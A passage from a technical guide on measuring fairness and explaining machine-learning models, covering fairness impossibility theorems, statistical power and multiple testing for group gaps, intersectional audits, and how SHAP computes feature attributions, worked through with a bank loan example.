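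Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with 8,000 hypothetical mortgage applicants. One third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with one tenth of the 2,000 young workers. A classifier that passes 30% of applicants in each group, regardless of whether they would repay, satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds but is useless. A better one still selects 30% of each group but passes 70% of those who would repay. This requires passing 26% of the young workers who would not repay, compared with 10% of the experienced ones, which violates equalized odds.

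Predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. As shares of a whole group, the true positives are p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate (1 − TPR), and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

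FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, but their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, their false positive rates must be 0.20 and 0.05. For example, if a bank is predicting who will repay a loan, 500 out of 1,000 applicants in the first group would repay, and the bank approves 400 of them. For 80% of its approvals to be correct, it must also approve 100 of the 500 who would default, or 20%. Out of 1,000 applicants in the second group, 200 would repay. The bank approves 160 of them, along with 40 of the 800 who would default, or 5%.

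Chouldechova used the identity to examine a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. (The positive label here is reoffending, so a false positive harms the person. In the loan example a false positive gets a loan.)

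Both were right about the numbers. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if PPV and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which raised the ratio further.

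The same arithmetic applies to the bank. The table shows how meeting each requirement would affect women if the bank did not change its decisions about men.

| | Men | Women now | Women, equalized odds | Women, demographic parity with TPR of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 72% | 56% | 66% | 72% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
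| Positive predictive value | 88% | 86% | 82% | 75% |

Moving from the present model to demographic parity gives loans to 24 more women who repay and 40 more who default. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a default harms the borrower and the bank, and on why the base rates differ.

### Kleinberg's theorem and its successors

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a conflict remains even when a model outputs scores and somebody else sets the threshold. They asked for calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which require that people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who are truly negative do too. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

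The loan example is enough to show why. Let m₁ be the average score of people who repay and m₀ the average score of those who default. By the balance conditions, men and women share both values. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

0.70 = 0.70 × m₁ + 0.30 × m₀ for men, and
0.60 = 0.60 × m₁ + 0.40 × m₀ for women.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.10 = 0.10 × (m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who repays must have a score of 1 and everyone who defaults a score of 0. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies equally to a loan officer's written estimates.

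*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a broader version. When base rates differ between groups, an informative but imperfect score can have at most one of three properties: independence (demographic parity at every threshold), separation (equalized odds at every threshold) and sufficiency (a score value means the same in each group, as in Chouldechova's definition of calibration).

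Their main theorem is that a model that passes a finite checklist of fairness criteria, however long, always fails some other criterion, even when the groups have equal base rates. This is because many fairness criteria compare the average of some function of the applicants' features between groups, and a finite number of these averages can agree while the groups' data still differ in some other way.

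The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including differences that no applicant would complain about, so it does not show that every model is unfair in a way that matters. It does show that passing a long list of metrics does not certify that a model is fair.

### Approximate fairness and choosing by harm

Most organisations do not demand exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) listed the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that the identity allows when each may differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. They found many, provided base rates differed by less than 20 points.

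Whether the bank's model can pass all three metrics depends on the tolerance. If the men's results stayed the same and the model approved 211 of the 240 women who repaid and 42 of the 160 who defaulted, the gaps between men and women would be about 2 points in true positive rate, 4 in false positive rate and 4 in PPV. The model would then pass all three with a 5-point tolerance. With a 3-point tolerance, no set of decisions about the women could pass all three. Their false positive rate would have to be at least 27% and their true positive rate at most 93%, which would limit their PPV to about 84%, below the required 84.5%.

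Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can nearly satisfy their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This doesn't contradict Bell's result, because what counts as "nearly" depends on the tolerance, and base rates 10 percentage points apart can be close enough when the tolerance is 5 points.

Bell and colleagues then used an optimiser to search each of five real datasets for a group of people whose selection would satisfy all three constraints without lowering PPV. It found one at every selection size in loan records from Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted. It found none for a German exam in Ukraine, with outcome rates of 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones. It also found none for a Ukrainian-language exam with rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, so a small difference in base rates doesn't guarantee success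 when both rates are low.

These experiments establish less than the paper's title suggests, because the optimiser selected people using their true outcomes, which aren't available to a real model when it makes a decision. A suitable set of decisions can exist even when there is no way to find it from incomes and debts. The same limitation applies to the 211 and 42 women above, since the bank would still have to train a model that produced those decisions.

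Better prediction helps reduce unfairness between groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows this for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. It adds the miscalibration between groups to the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome, giving more weight to cases where both groups are well represented. The total always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative ones.

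In the bank's records, women make up 36% of those who repaid and 47% of those who defaulted. The bank can't change that 11-point difference by adjusting its model, but cutting the squared error from 0.15 to 0.10 would shrink the total by a third. An adjustment that closes one gap but makes the scores less accurate increases the total. Because the identity adds signed quantities, large gaps in opposite directions can cancel and leave a small total, as they can in AIF360's average odds difference.

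If the model can't meet all the tolerances at once, the bank has to decide which metric to give up. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* attributes the conflict to different understandings of fairness and concludes that no mathematical approach can resolve it. How the model will be used usually narrows the choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a medical screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

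Chouldechova shows how to measure the harm from such a choice. If a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence, a 20-point gap in false positive rates means that people who would not reoffend serve an average of 0.4 years more in one group than in the other. The bank's claim is about creditworthy women, so equal opportunity is the metric to hold fixed. The bank should still publish the other metrics, because a committee that approves equal true positive rates ought to know how they affect defaults.

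### What the toolkits leave out

The libraries make some of these comparisons much easier than others. In *seeBias*, Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that AIF360, Fairlearn and a third package, fairmodels, had no direct way to check calibration by group. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of reducing calibration to one number. AIF360's current documentation still lists no such check among its classification metrics. It does list "generalized" true and false positive rates, which are the average scores of the truly positive and truly negative cases. A team can therefore use AIF360 to test both of Kleinberg's balance conditions but not the calibration condition that conflicts with them.

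Ning and colleagues built a package, seeBias, to fill the gap and tried it on two problems. The first was predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data. The usual table showed higher true and false positive rates for Black defendants, especially men. The calibration plots also showed that the model overestimated Black women's risk of reoffending. That finding needs retesting on new data, because the team trained and evaluated the model on the same 5,278 people.

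Their second model predicted whether patients' circulation would return after a cardiac arrest, and they tested it on 11,730 held-out cases. True and false positive rates differed little between racial groups, so a team that checked only equalized odds would probably have found the model acceptable. But PPV was notably lower for Black patients, so a positive prediction was less reliable for them.

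The bank can add both checks without a new toolkit. Fairlearn's MetricFrame, which computes a metric separately for each group, accepts scikit-learn's precision function, and precision is another name for PPV. MetricFrame also accepts user-written functions, so the bank can check calibration with one that subtracts the share who repaid from the average score. The bank would pass in the scores instead of the decisions and run MetricFrame once for each score band. Averaging over all the bands at once would let overestimates in the high bands cancel underestimates in the low bands.

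## Deciding whether a fairness gap is real

The bank measured its 10-point gap in true positive rate on 660 past borrowers who repaid, 420 men and 240 women. A different 660 borrowers would have produced a somewhat different gap, even with the same model. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people,

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

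The bank's figures give a standard error of √[0.90 × 0.10/420 + 0.80 × 0.20/240] = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives the range of about 4 to 16 points mentioned earlier. If the bank repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. Since the whole interval lies above the 3-point tolerance, the bank can conclude that the model fails, but not by how much.

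The gap in false positive rate is also 10 points, but only 180 men and 160 women defaulted, so its interval runs from 1 to 19 points. The bank can't tell from these records whether the true gap exceeds 3 points.

A standard error does not account for wrong labels or for applicants whom the bank refused and never observed. More records of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting either problem.

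### How many records a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that exists. With two groups of equal size, a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time has 80% power when each group contains

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where p is the rate in question and d is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At p = 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. Only people with the relevant true label count. If the metric is the true positive rate and the base rate is 10%, the test therefore needs about 15,700 people per group. Halving the gap quadruples these numbers.

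The bank's true positive rates are around 0.85, so detecting a 3-point gap would take about 2,220 repaying borrowers in each group, which means about 3,700 women. With the records it has, the bank can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. It would miss a real 5-point gap more than half the time.

Failing to detect a gap also doesn't establish the bank's claim that the gap is at most 3 points. To support that claim, the whole interval has to lie within 3 points of zero. Even if the model had no gap, the bank would need about 3,000 repaying borrowers per group for an 80% chance of getting such an interval. If the true gap were 2 points, it would need about 20,000.

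The underlying question is who bears the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, with a "pessimist", who presumes that it is unfair until the data prove otherwise. The test is whether the model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well. For a measured rate m on n people, the optimist accepts any claimed minimum up to m + 1.64√[m(1 − m)/n], and the pessimist only up to m − 1.64√[m(1 − m)/n].

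The bank approved 80% of 240 creditworthy women, so the optimist would accept a claim that the true rate is at least 84%, and the pessimist a claim that it is at least 76%. If the bank had records for only ten creditworthy women and had approved eight, the optimist would accept 100% and the pessimist 59%. A bank can therefore do better under the optimist's rule by having fewer records. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this, although the optimist's score tended to rise when they simulated collecting more data on standard datasets. The pessimist's rule makes more sense for assurance, because the committee has to rely on the claim being true.

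### Bootstrap intervals and the largest of many gaps

For metrics with a less convenient standard error formula, such as a ratio of selection rates, a team can use the bootstrap instead. The software draws 1,000 records at random from the bank's 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the metric, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For the gap between men and women in true positive rate, this would give nearly the same interval as the formula's 4 to 16 points.

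The bootstrap works badly for the largest gap among many groups, which is what Fairlearn reports by default. Suppose a model's true approval rate for creditworthy applicants is 85% in every group, and the bank measures the rate on 100 of these applicants per group. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 4 points between two groups, and about 11 points between the highest and lowest of ten groups.

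Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common summaries of group differences have this upward bias. Bootstrapping doesn't remove it, because each resample adds noise to rates that are already noisy. They found that the resulting intervals can miss the true disparity far more often than their stated confidence level implies. One summary, the variance of the groups' rates, has a simple correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the corrected value as the observed variance minus the average squared standard error, or zero if the result is negative. In the ten-group example, the corrected variance is close to zero, as it should be.

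Testing many groups separately makes false alarms more likely. If a model is fair to 20 groups and the bank runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the bank flags a group only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if none existed) is below 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the groups with the k smallest p-values.

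For example, suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 respectively and flags three groups, while Bonferroni compares them all with 0.01 and flags one. Both corrections reduce the power to detect real gaps in small groups.

### Small intersectional groups

Intersectional groups combine several characteristics, such as Black women over 50, and their number grows quickly as characteristics are added. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Most of these groups would contain few people or none.

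Michael Kearns and colleagues propose multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, which gives less weight to the noisiest estimates. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If a model is right for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the population, the weighted gap is 0.007, which passes a limit of 0.01, as would any other gap in a group that small.

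In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to every group but choose the statistical method by group size. To compare selection rates, they count the selected and unselected people in the group and in the rest of the population. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an interval based on the standard error. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible split of people among these four categories as equally likely. They then update this with the counts and report the middle 95% of the resulting probability distribution for the gap. Either way, they report a violation only if the interval excludes zero.

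The change of method matters because ordinary intervals can be far too narrow for tiny groups. One group in the census data contained two people, and the model had selected neither. Every bootstrap resample therefore gave that group a selection rate of zero, and the resulting interval for the gap was −0.204 to −0.192. The Bayesian interval was −0.190 to 0.488, which much better reflects how little one can learn from two people.

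Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of ten must be refused before the disparity is statistically significant. If the model refuses 90% of applicants, even a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 members for the disparity to be significant.

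*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how quickly the chance of detecting a gap grows with the number of truly positive cases in a group. In a simulation with the true positive rate set to 70% in a small group and 85% elsewhere, the test found the gap significant in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 positive cases, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. At a base rate of 10%, 120 positive cases would require a group of 1,200 people.

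Real lending data can fall well short of this. The same work audited about 31 groups in a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, using half the records for testing, and certified an average of 0.3 violations. With about 11 positive cases in a typical group, this result provides almost no evidence about whether the model was fair to most of the groups.

### An audit that failed without warning

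Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how a whole fairness audit behaves when the right answer is known. They generated artificial patients for 16 disease-prediction tasks, with 12,000 patients per disease in each of three random cohorts, and compared groups along 15 characteristics such as income, insurance and race. They also calculated the power to detect an equalized odds difference of 0.05:

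| People per group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 26% |
| 4,000 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 73% |
| 12,000 | 88% |

Roy and colleagues write that 80% power takes roughly 8,000 people per group, but in their table power reaches 80% somewhere between 8,000 and 12,000. The table also lists 0.046 as the smallest detectable gap at 1,000 people per group, although the chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 at that size is only 15%. A team that read only the column of smallest detectable gaps would collect far too little data. The power figures fit the formula above if only about one person in six has a positive label, while the smallest detectable gap seems to be calculated from everyone in the group.

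None of the benchmark's 78 groups reached 8,000 people, and the median group had 308, so large gaps often had weaker evidence than small ones. The average gap by race was 0.274 and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The gap by food security was only 0.185 but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The average gap by age was 0.113 and was never significant, but the test could reliably detect only gaps above 0.33. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside every result.

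The audit also included a diagnostic for finding the cause of a gap. It altered the model's proxy features, which stand in for group membership, and measured how much the predictions changed. It also compared the size of the model's errors between groups. Based on these measurements, it attributed the gap to the model or to faulty labels, or reported no material disparity. It was correct in all 144 cases with one cause present and the correct proxies listed.

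Roy and colleagues then gave the diagnostic the wrong list of proxies in 48 cases where the model was at fault. It failed every time, reporting no material disparity in 36 cases and attributing the fault to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in the output distinguished these failures from valid results. A bank could make the same mistake by testing job tenure as a proxy when the real proxy was postcode.

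The study shows how an audit can fail, but not how often real audits do, because the patients were artificial and the team chose how the disparities arose. It still gives auditors good reason to list the features they tested and explain why they chose them.

### One model, 28 scores

Even with plenty of data, a fairness score depends on which people the team includes and how it groups them. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured this in *One Model Many Scores* with a multiverse analysis, which repeats a calculation under every combination of plausible choices. Their models used US census data to predict who had public health insurance, and they compared racial groups using Fairlearn's equalized odds difference.

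They varied three choices that affect only the evaluation:

- **Grouping:** compare each racial group separately, or compare white people with everyone else.
- **Exclusions:** keep or remove the racial groups that the team had left out of the training data.
- **Population:** use everyone or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only.

This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score a model without changing any of its predictions. For a model with a typical amount of variation, including everyone and keeping the groups separate gave a score of 0.638, while other choices gave a perfect score of 0. For 94.5% of the models in the study, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

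Much of this range probably comes from tiny groups, since the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. A single case can push such a group's rate to 0 or 1, as in Fairlearn's 18-record example, and excluding the group or merging it with others removes the extreme value. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much scores would vary among large groups, but a team that wanted a good score could still have found one without breaking the toolkit's rules.

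Declaring the exclusions and test population in advance, along with the metric, groups and tolerance, prevents this kind of search. The bank could still declare a bad choice, such as merging groups when it already knows that will hide a gap. Simson and colleagues didn't test advance declaration, but they recommend making the choices explicit and publishing all the results. The bank can name one evaluation as the basis for its decision and publish the other 27 beside it.

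### Variation between training runs

Retraining can change a result too. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS reoffending data into training and test records 20 times, and trained a new model on each split. For one small group, a rule that flagged any gap above 10 points found a violation in about half the splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same answer in all 20. In the census data, even the size-adaptive test's result depended on the split for at least one group. Each split changed both the training records and the people in the test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of testing on different people.

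Attempts to reduce a gap had similarly varied results in the *KAISEN* benchmark. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group reduced the equalized odds difference in 19 of 48 runs and increased it in 28, with an average change close to zero. Choosing separate thresholds for each group reduced it in all 48. A bank that releases one model gets the result of one run, so a method that helps only on average may still widen the gap in that model.

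Simson and colleagues repeated their entire analysis of model design with five random seeds and found a similar overall spread of scores each time. That makes their general finding more credible, but it doesn't show that any single model's score would stay about the same if the model were retrained.

If the bank has already trained the model and will not change it, the relevant uncertainty is the confidence interval from the test records. If the bank retrains every month, it needs to measure the gap again each time, and training runs with several different seeds would show how much the gap usually varies. Even a change in numerical precision can alter the conclusion. A release limit tighter than the sampling noise will block some models by chance.

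### Whether to act on a gap

After measuring a gap, the bank must still decide what to do about it. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose choosing among four responses according to "statistical actionability", the degree to which the evidence justifies intervening. They judge this by the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a level that matters, the width of its confidence interval, and the number of positive cases in the smaller group. The bank decides how much evidence it needs, given the downsides of acting and of waiting.

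The bank's 10-point gap in true positive rate would probably need mitigation, since the whole interval lies above the tolerance. If the bank had data on only 12 creditworthy women over 60 and had approved 8 of them, the gap would look large, but collecting more data would be the right response. Monitoring is appropriate when there may be a problem but the evidence is weaker, and a 1-point gap with a narrow interval needs no action.

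Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones in simulations:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the size of the gap | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Act on the confidence interval | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Statistical actionability | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The average cost fell by 19% compared with acting on the size of the gap, a much smaller drop than in the error rates. Collecting data and monitoring presumably have their own costs. The error rates need some caution, because a rule that always mitigates should never miss a biased case, yet its miss rate in the table is 0.5%.

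In 38 audits of standard datasets, acting on the gap alone would have led to mitigation in 32. Fan and Wang's rule recommended mitigation in only 8, and recommended collecting data instead in 20 of the other 24. There was no independent record of which audits deserved action, so these figures don't show whether the rule's greater caution made it right more often.

The rule did worst when serious bias was rare. In that simulation, the version with calibrated thresholds cost 54.5% more than the best possible rule, because it waited too long for evidence. Fan and Wang suggest pooling outside data or taking precautions when the harm would be severe. They haven't yet tested the rule on decisions in a working organisation.

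Waiting for more data can harm the people affected. The bank would need about 12,400 held-out records, with its present mix of borrowers, to show that a model with no gap meets the 3-point tolerance, and it learns who repaid only months or years after lending. Monitoring can also be slow. In the *KAISEN* benchmark, an alarm for widening gaps detected 40 of 48 planted changes at its middle setting, after an average of about 3,000 more patients. All 27 of its false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, so a setting that works for one population may fail in another.

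Some groups will never be large enough for a conclusive test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating them as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as the features the model uses, the ways group membership could affect the outcome, and the organisation's documented practice. If the bank has only 12 creditworthy women over 60 in its records, it can still check whether the model penalises career breaks or counts a pension as income.

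## Computing feature attributions

The bank can check whether its model penalises career breaks by computing feature attributions for the people affected. For the applicant who scored 0.50 against an average of 0.64, the attributions were −0.11 for her debts, −0.06 for her short time in the job and +0.03 for her income. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients each define attributions differently, so readers can learn little from the numbers without knowing which method produced them.

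### Shapley values for one applicant

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to attribute a model's output to its features. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

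The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. Suppose the loan model has just three features and the value function gives these results for the applicant:

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Debts | 0.55 |
| Job | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.67 |
| Debts and job | 0.47 |
| Debts and income | 0.58 |
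| Job and income | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.50 |

If the software reveals her debts first, the score falls by 0.09, from 0.64 to 0.55. If it reveals her job first and then her debts, the debts lower the score by 0.13, from 0.60 to 0.47, because this model subtracts more for debts when someone is new in a job. The Shapley value is the average change over all six orders in which the three features can appear. Her debts lower the score by 0.09 in three of these orders and by 0.13 in the other three, so their attribution is −0.11.

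For n features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. The proof takes as given a value function, which assigns an output to every subset of the features. It doesn't specify what the output should be when an applicant's debts are left out, and most models can't process a record with arbitrary gaps.

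### Filling in the missing features

There are two main ways to define the value function. The marginal version keeps the known features at the applicant's values and fills in the rest from other people's records, whatever those people's known features look like. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. With f for the model, x for the applicant and X for a randomly chosen person,

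marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with two features that are always equal. Both are 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the results are as follows:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
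|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Attribution to x₂** | 0 | 0.25 |

The value functions differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the marginal version, x₁ still varies as it does in the population, so the average output stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too, so the average output rises to 1. The feature x₂ then adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.25.

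Marginal attributions describe which features the model uses, while conditional attributions describe which features carry information about its output in the data. Suppose a bank stores each applicant's debts twice and the model reads only the first copy. Someone debugging the model wants the second copy's attribution to be zero, because changing that copy does not affect the output.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in general, because an attribution concerns what happens when somebody changes a program's inputs, and changing one input doesn't change the others. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they present one experiment that supports each version.

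In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. As they point out, this follows almost directly from the formula for a linear model, because a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models with interactions.

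In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to discover which genes affect the response to a drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because the model had used only some genes from each correlated group, and the conditional ranking also gave credit to the others. This would suit a researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests, but not a bank explaining its model's refusal, because the bank's letter could cite a feature that the model never used.

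The marginal version has its own weakness, because computing it requires running the model on combinations such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which never occur in the data. A model that outputs 6x₁ − 5x₂ makes the same prediction as the original for every real person, but its marginal attributions are 3.0 and −2.5. Training gives little control over how a model behaves on combinations that don't occur, and that behaviour affects every marginal attribution when features depend on each other.

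### What SHAP computes by default

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which yields the marginal version. The SHAP software still works this way. According to its documentation, KernelExplainer, which works with any model, simulates a missing feature by substituting values from the background data, so it gives 0.5 and 0 on the copied-feature example.

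For tree models, TreeExplainer's default setting has been "auto" since version 0.47, according to SHAP's page on that function. With this setting, TreeExplainer computes marginal values, which the library calls "interventional", if the user passes background data. Otherwise it uses a "path-dependent" method. When this method reaches a split on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. When the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training records went down each. If the tree splits only on x₁, the path-dependent method also gives 0.5 and 0.

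In general, though, path-dependent values are neither marginal nor conditional. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to people who have both a steady job and low debts, and 0 to everyone else. Of ten people in the training data, four have both, four have neither, one has only the job and one has only the low debts. Two trees can implement this rule, one by asking about the job first and the other by asking about debts first. For a person with both, the attributions are:

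| | Job | Low debts |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, job first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, debts first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first tree, knowing that a person has a steady job leads to a branch where four of five people have low debts, so the average score is 0.8. Knowing only that the person has low debts gives 0.5, because the method averages over the job question without accounting for the fact that people with low debts usually have steady jobs. The two trees give everyone the same score, but the order of the questions determines which feature looks three times as important as the other.

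*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar pair of trees whose top-ranked features differ for a sizeable part of the data. It also shows that more data doesn't fix the problem. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a pair in which the same feature has a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in the other. A bank that wants marginal values should pass background data explicitly and record that it did.

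### How the software avoids trying every combination

Three features have eight possible combinations, but 30 features have more than a billion. KernelSHAP therefore samples combinations and fits a linear regression in which each feature is either known or unknown. The coefficients estimate the Shapley values if a combination with k of the M features known has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

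where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With 12 features, a combination with one known feature has 252 times the weight of one with six. Combinations with few or many known features count most because they show what a feature does almost alone or on top of nearly everything else.

For a model with M features, KernelExplainer tries 2M + 2,048 combinations by default. That covers every combination for up to 11 features, but only 2,108 of about a billion for 30, so runs with different random seeds give somewhat different attributions. According to the documentation, the default since version 0.47 also keeps only the ten most important features. If the bank's model uses 30, at least 20 will have zero attribution, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores them. Patel (2026) switched off an older form of this selection in *When Feature Representation Changes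 Local Explanations* to avoid such zeros.

TreeSHAP needs no sampling because a tree sends many combinations to the same leaf. The path-dependent algorithm tracks what share of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf, and computes all the attributions in one pass through the tree. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. By comparison, each added feature about doubles the time needed to apply the formula directly. The marginal algorithm passes through each tree once per background record. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced the TreeExplainer software, estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to give stable explanations in its experiments on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features.

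TreeSHAP's developers call it exact, which means it computes the Shapley values of its own value function without sampling error. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows with a small tree that the path-dependent value function isn't the conditional average the developers said it was.

### Background data and units

The choice of background data can change an attribution's size and even its sign. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its average in the background data. If a linear loan model subtracts 0.01 from the score for every $1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes $21,000, the attribution for debt is negative when the background average is below $21,000 and positive when it is above.

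| Background data | Average debt | Attribution to debts |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $10,000 | −0.11 |
| Approved applicants | $6,000 | −0.15 |
| Refused applicants | $25,000 | +0.04 |

All three attributions are correct. Her debts are high for an applicant but lower than those of the average refused applicant. A bank that names the "main reason" in a refusal letter should therefore choose the comparison in advance. Approved applicants are a natural choice if the letter is meant to explain why she was refused.

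The number of background records also matters. SHAP's basic masker for tables, which replaces missing features, keeps at most 100 records by default. If the scores of the background records have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.02, which is large compared with an attribution of +0.03. According to SHAP's release notes, version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message that appears when the library discards background records.

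The KernelExplainer documentation suggests summarising a large background set with k-means to save time. This replaces groups of similar records with their averages. Patel avoided it because his data stored occupations as code numbers. Averaging these can produce a fractional code that matches no occupation, so applicants would be compared with records that have no valid occupation.

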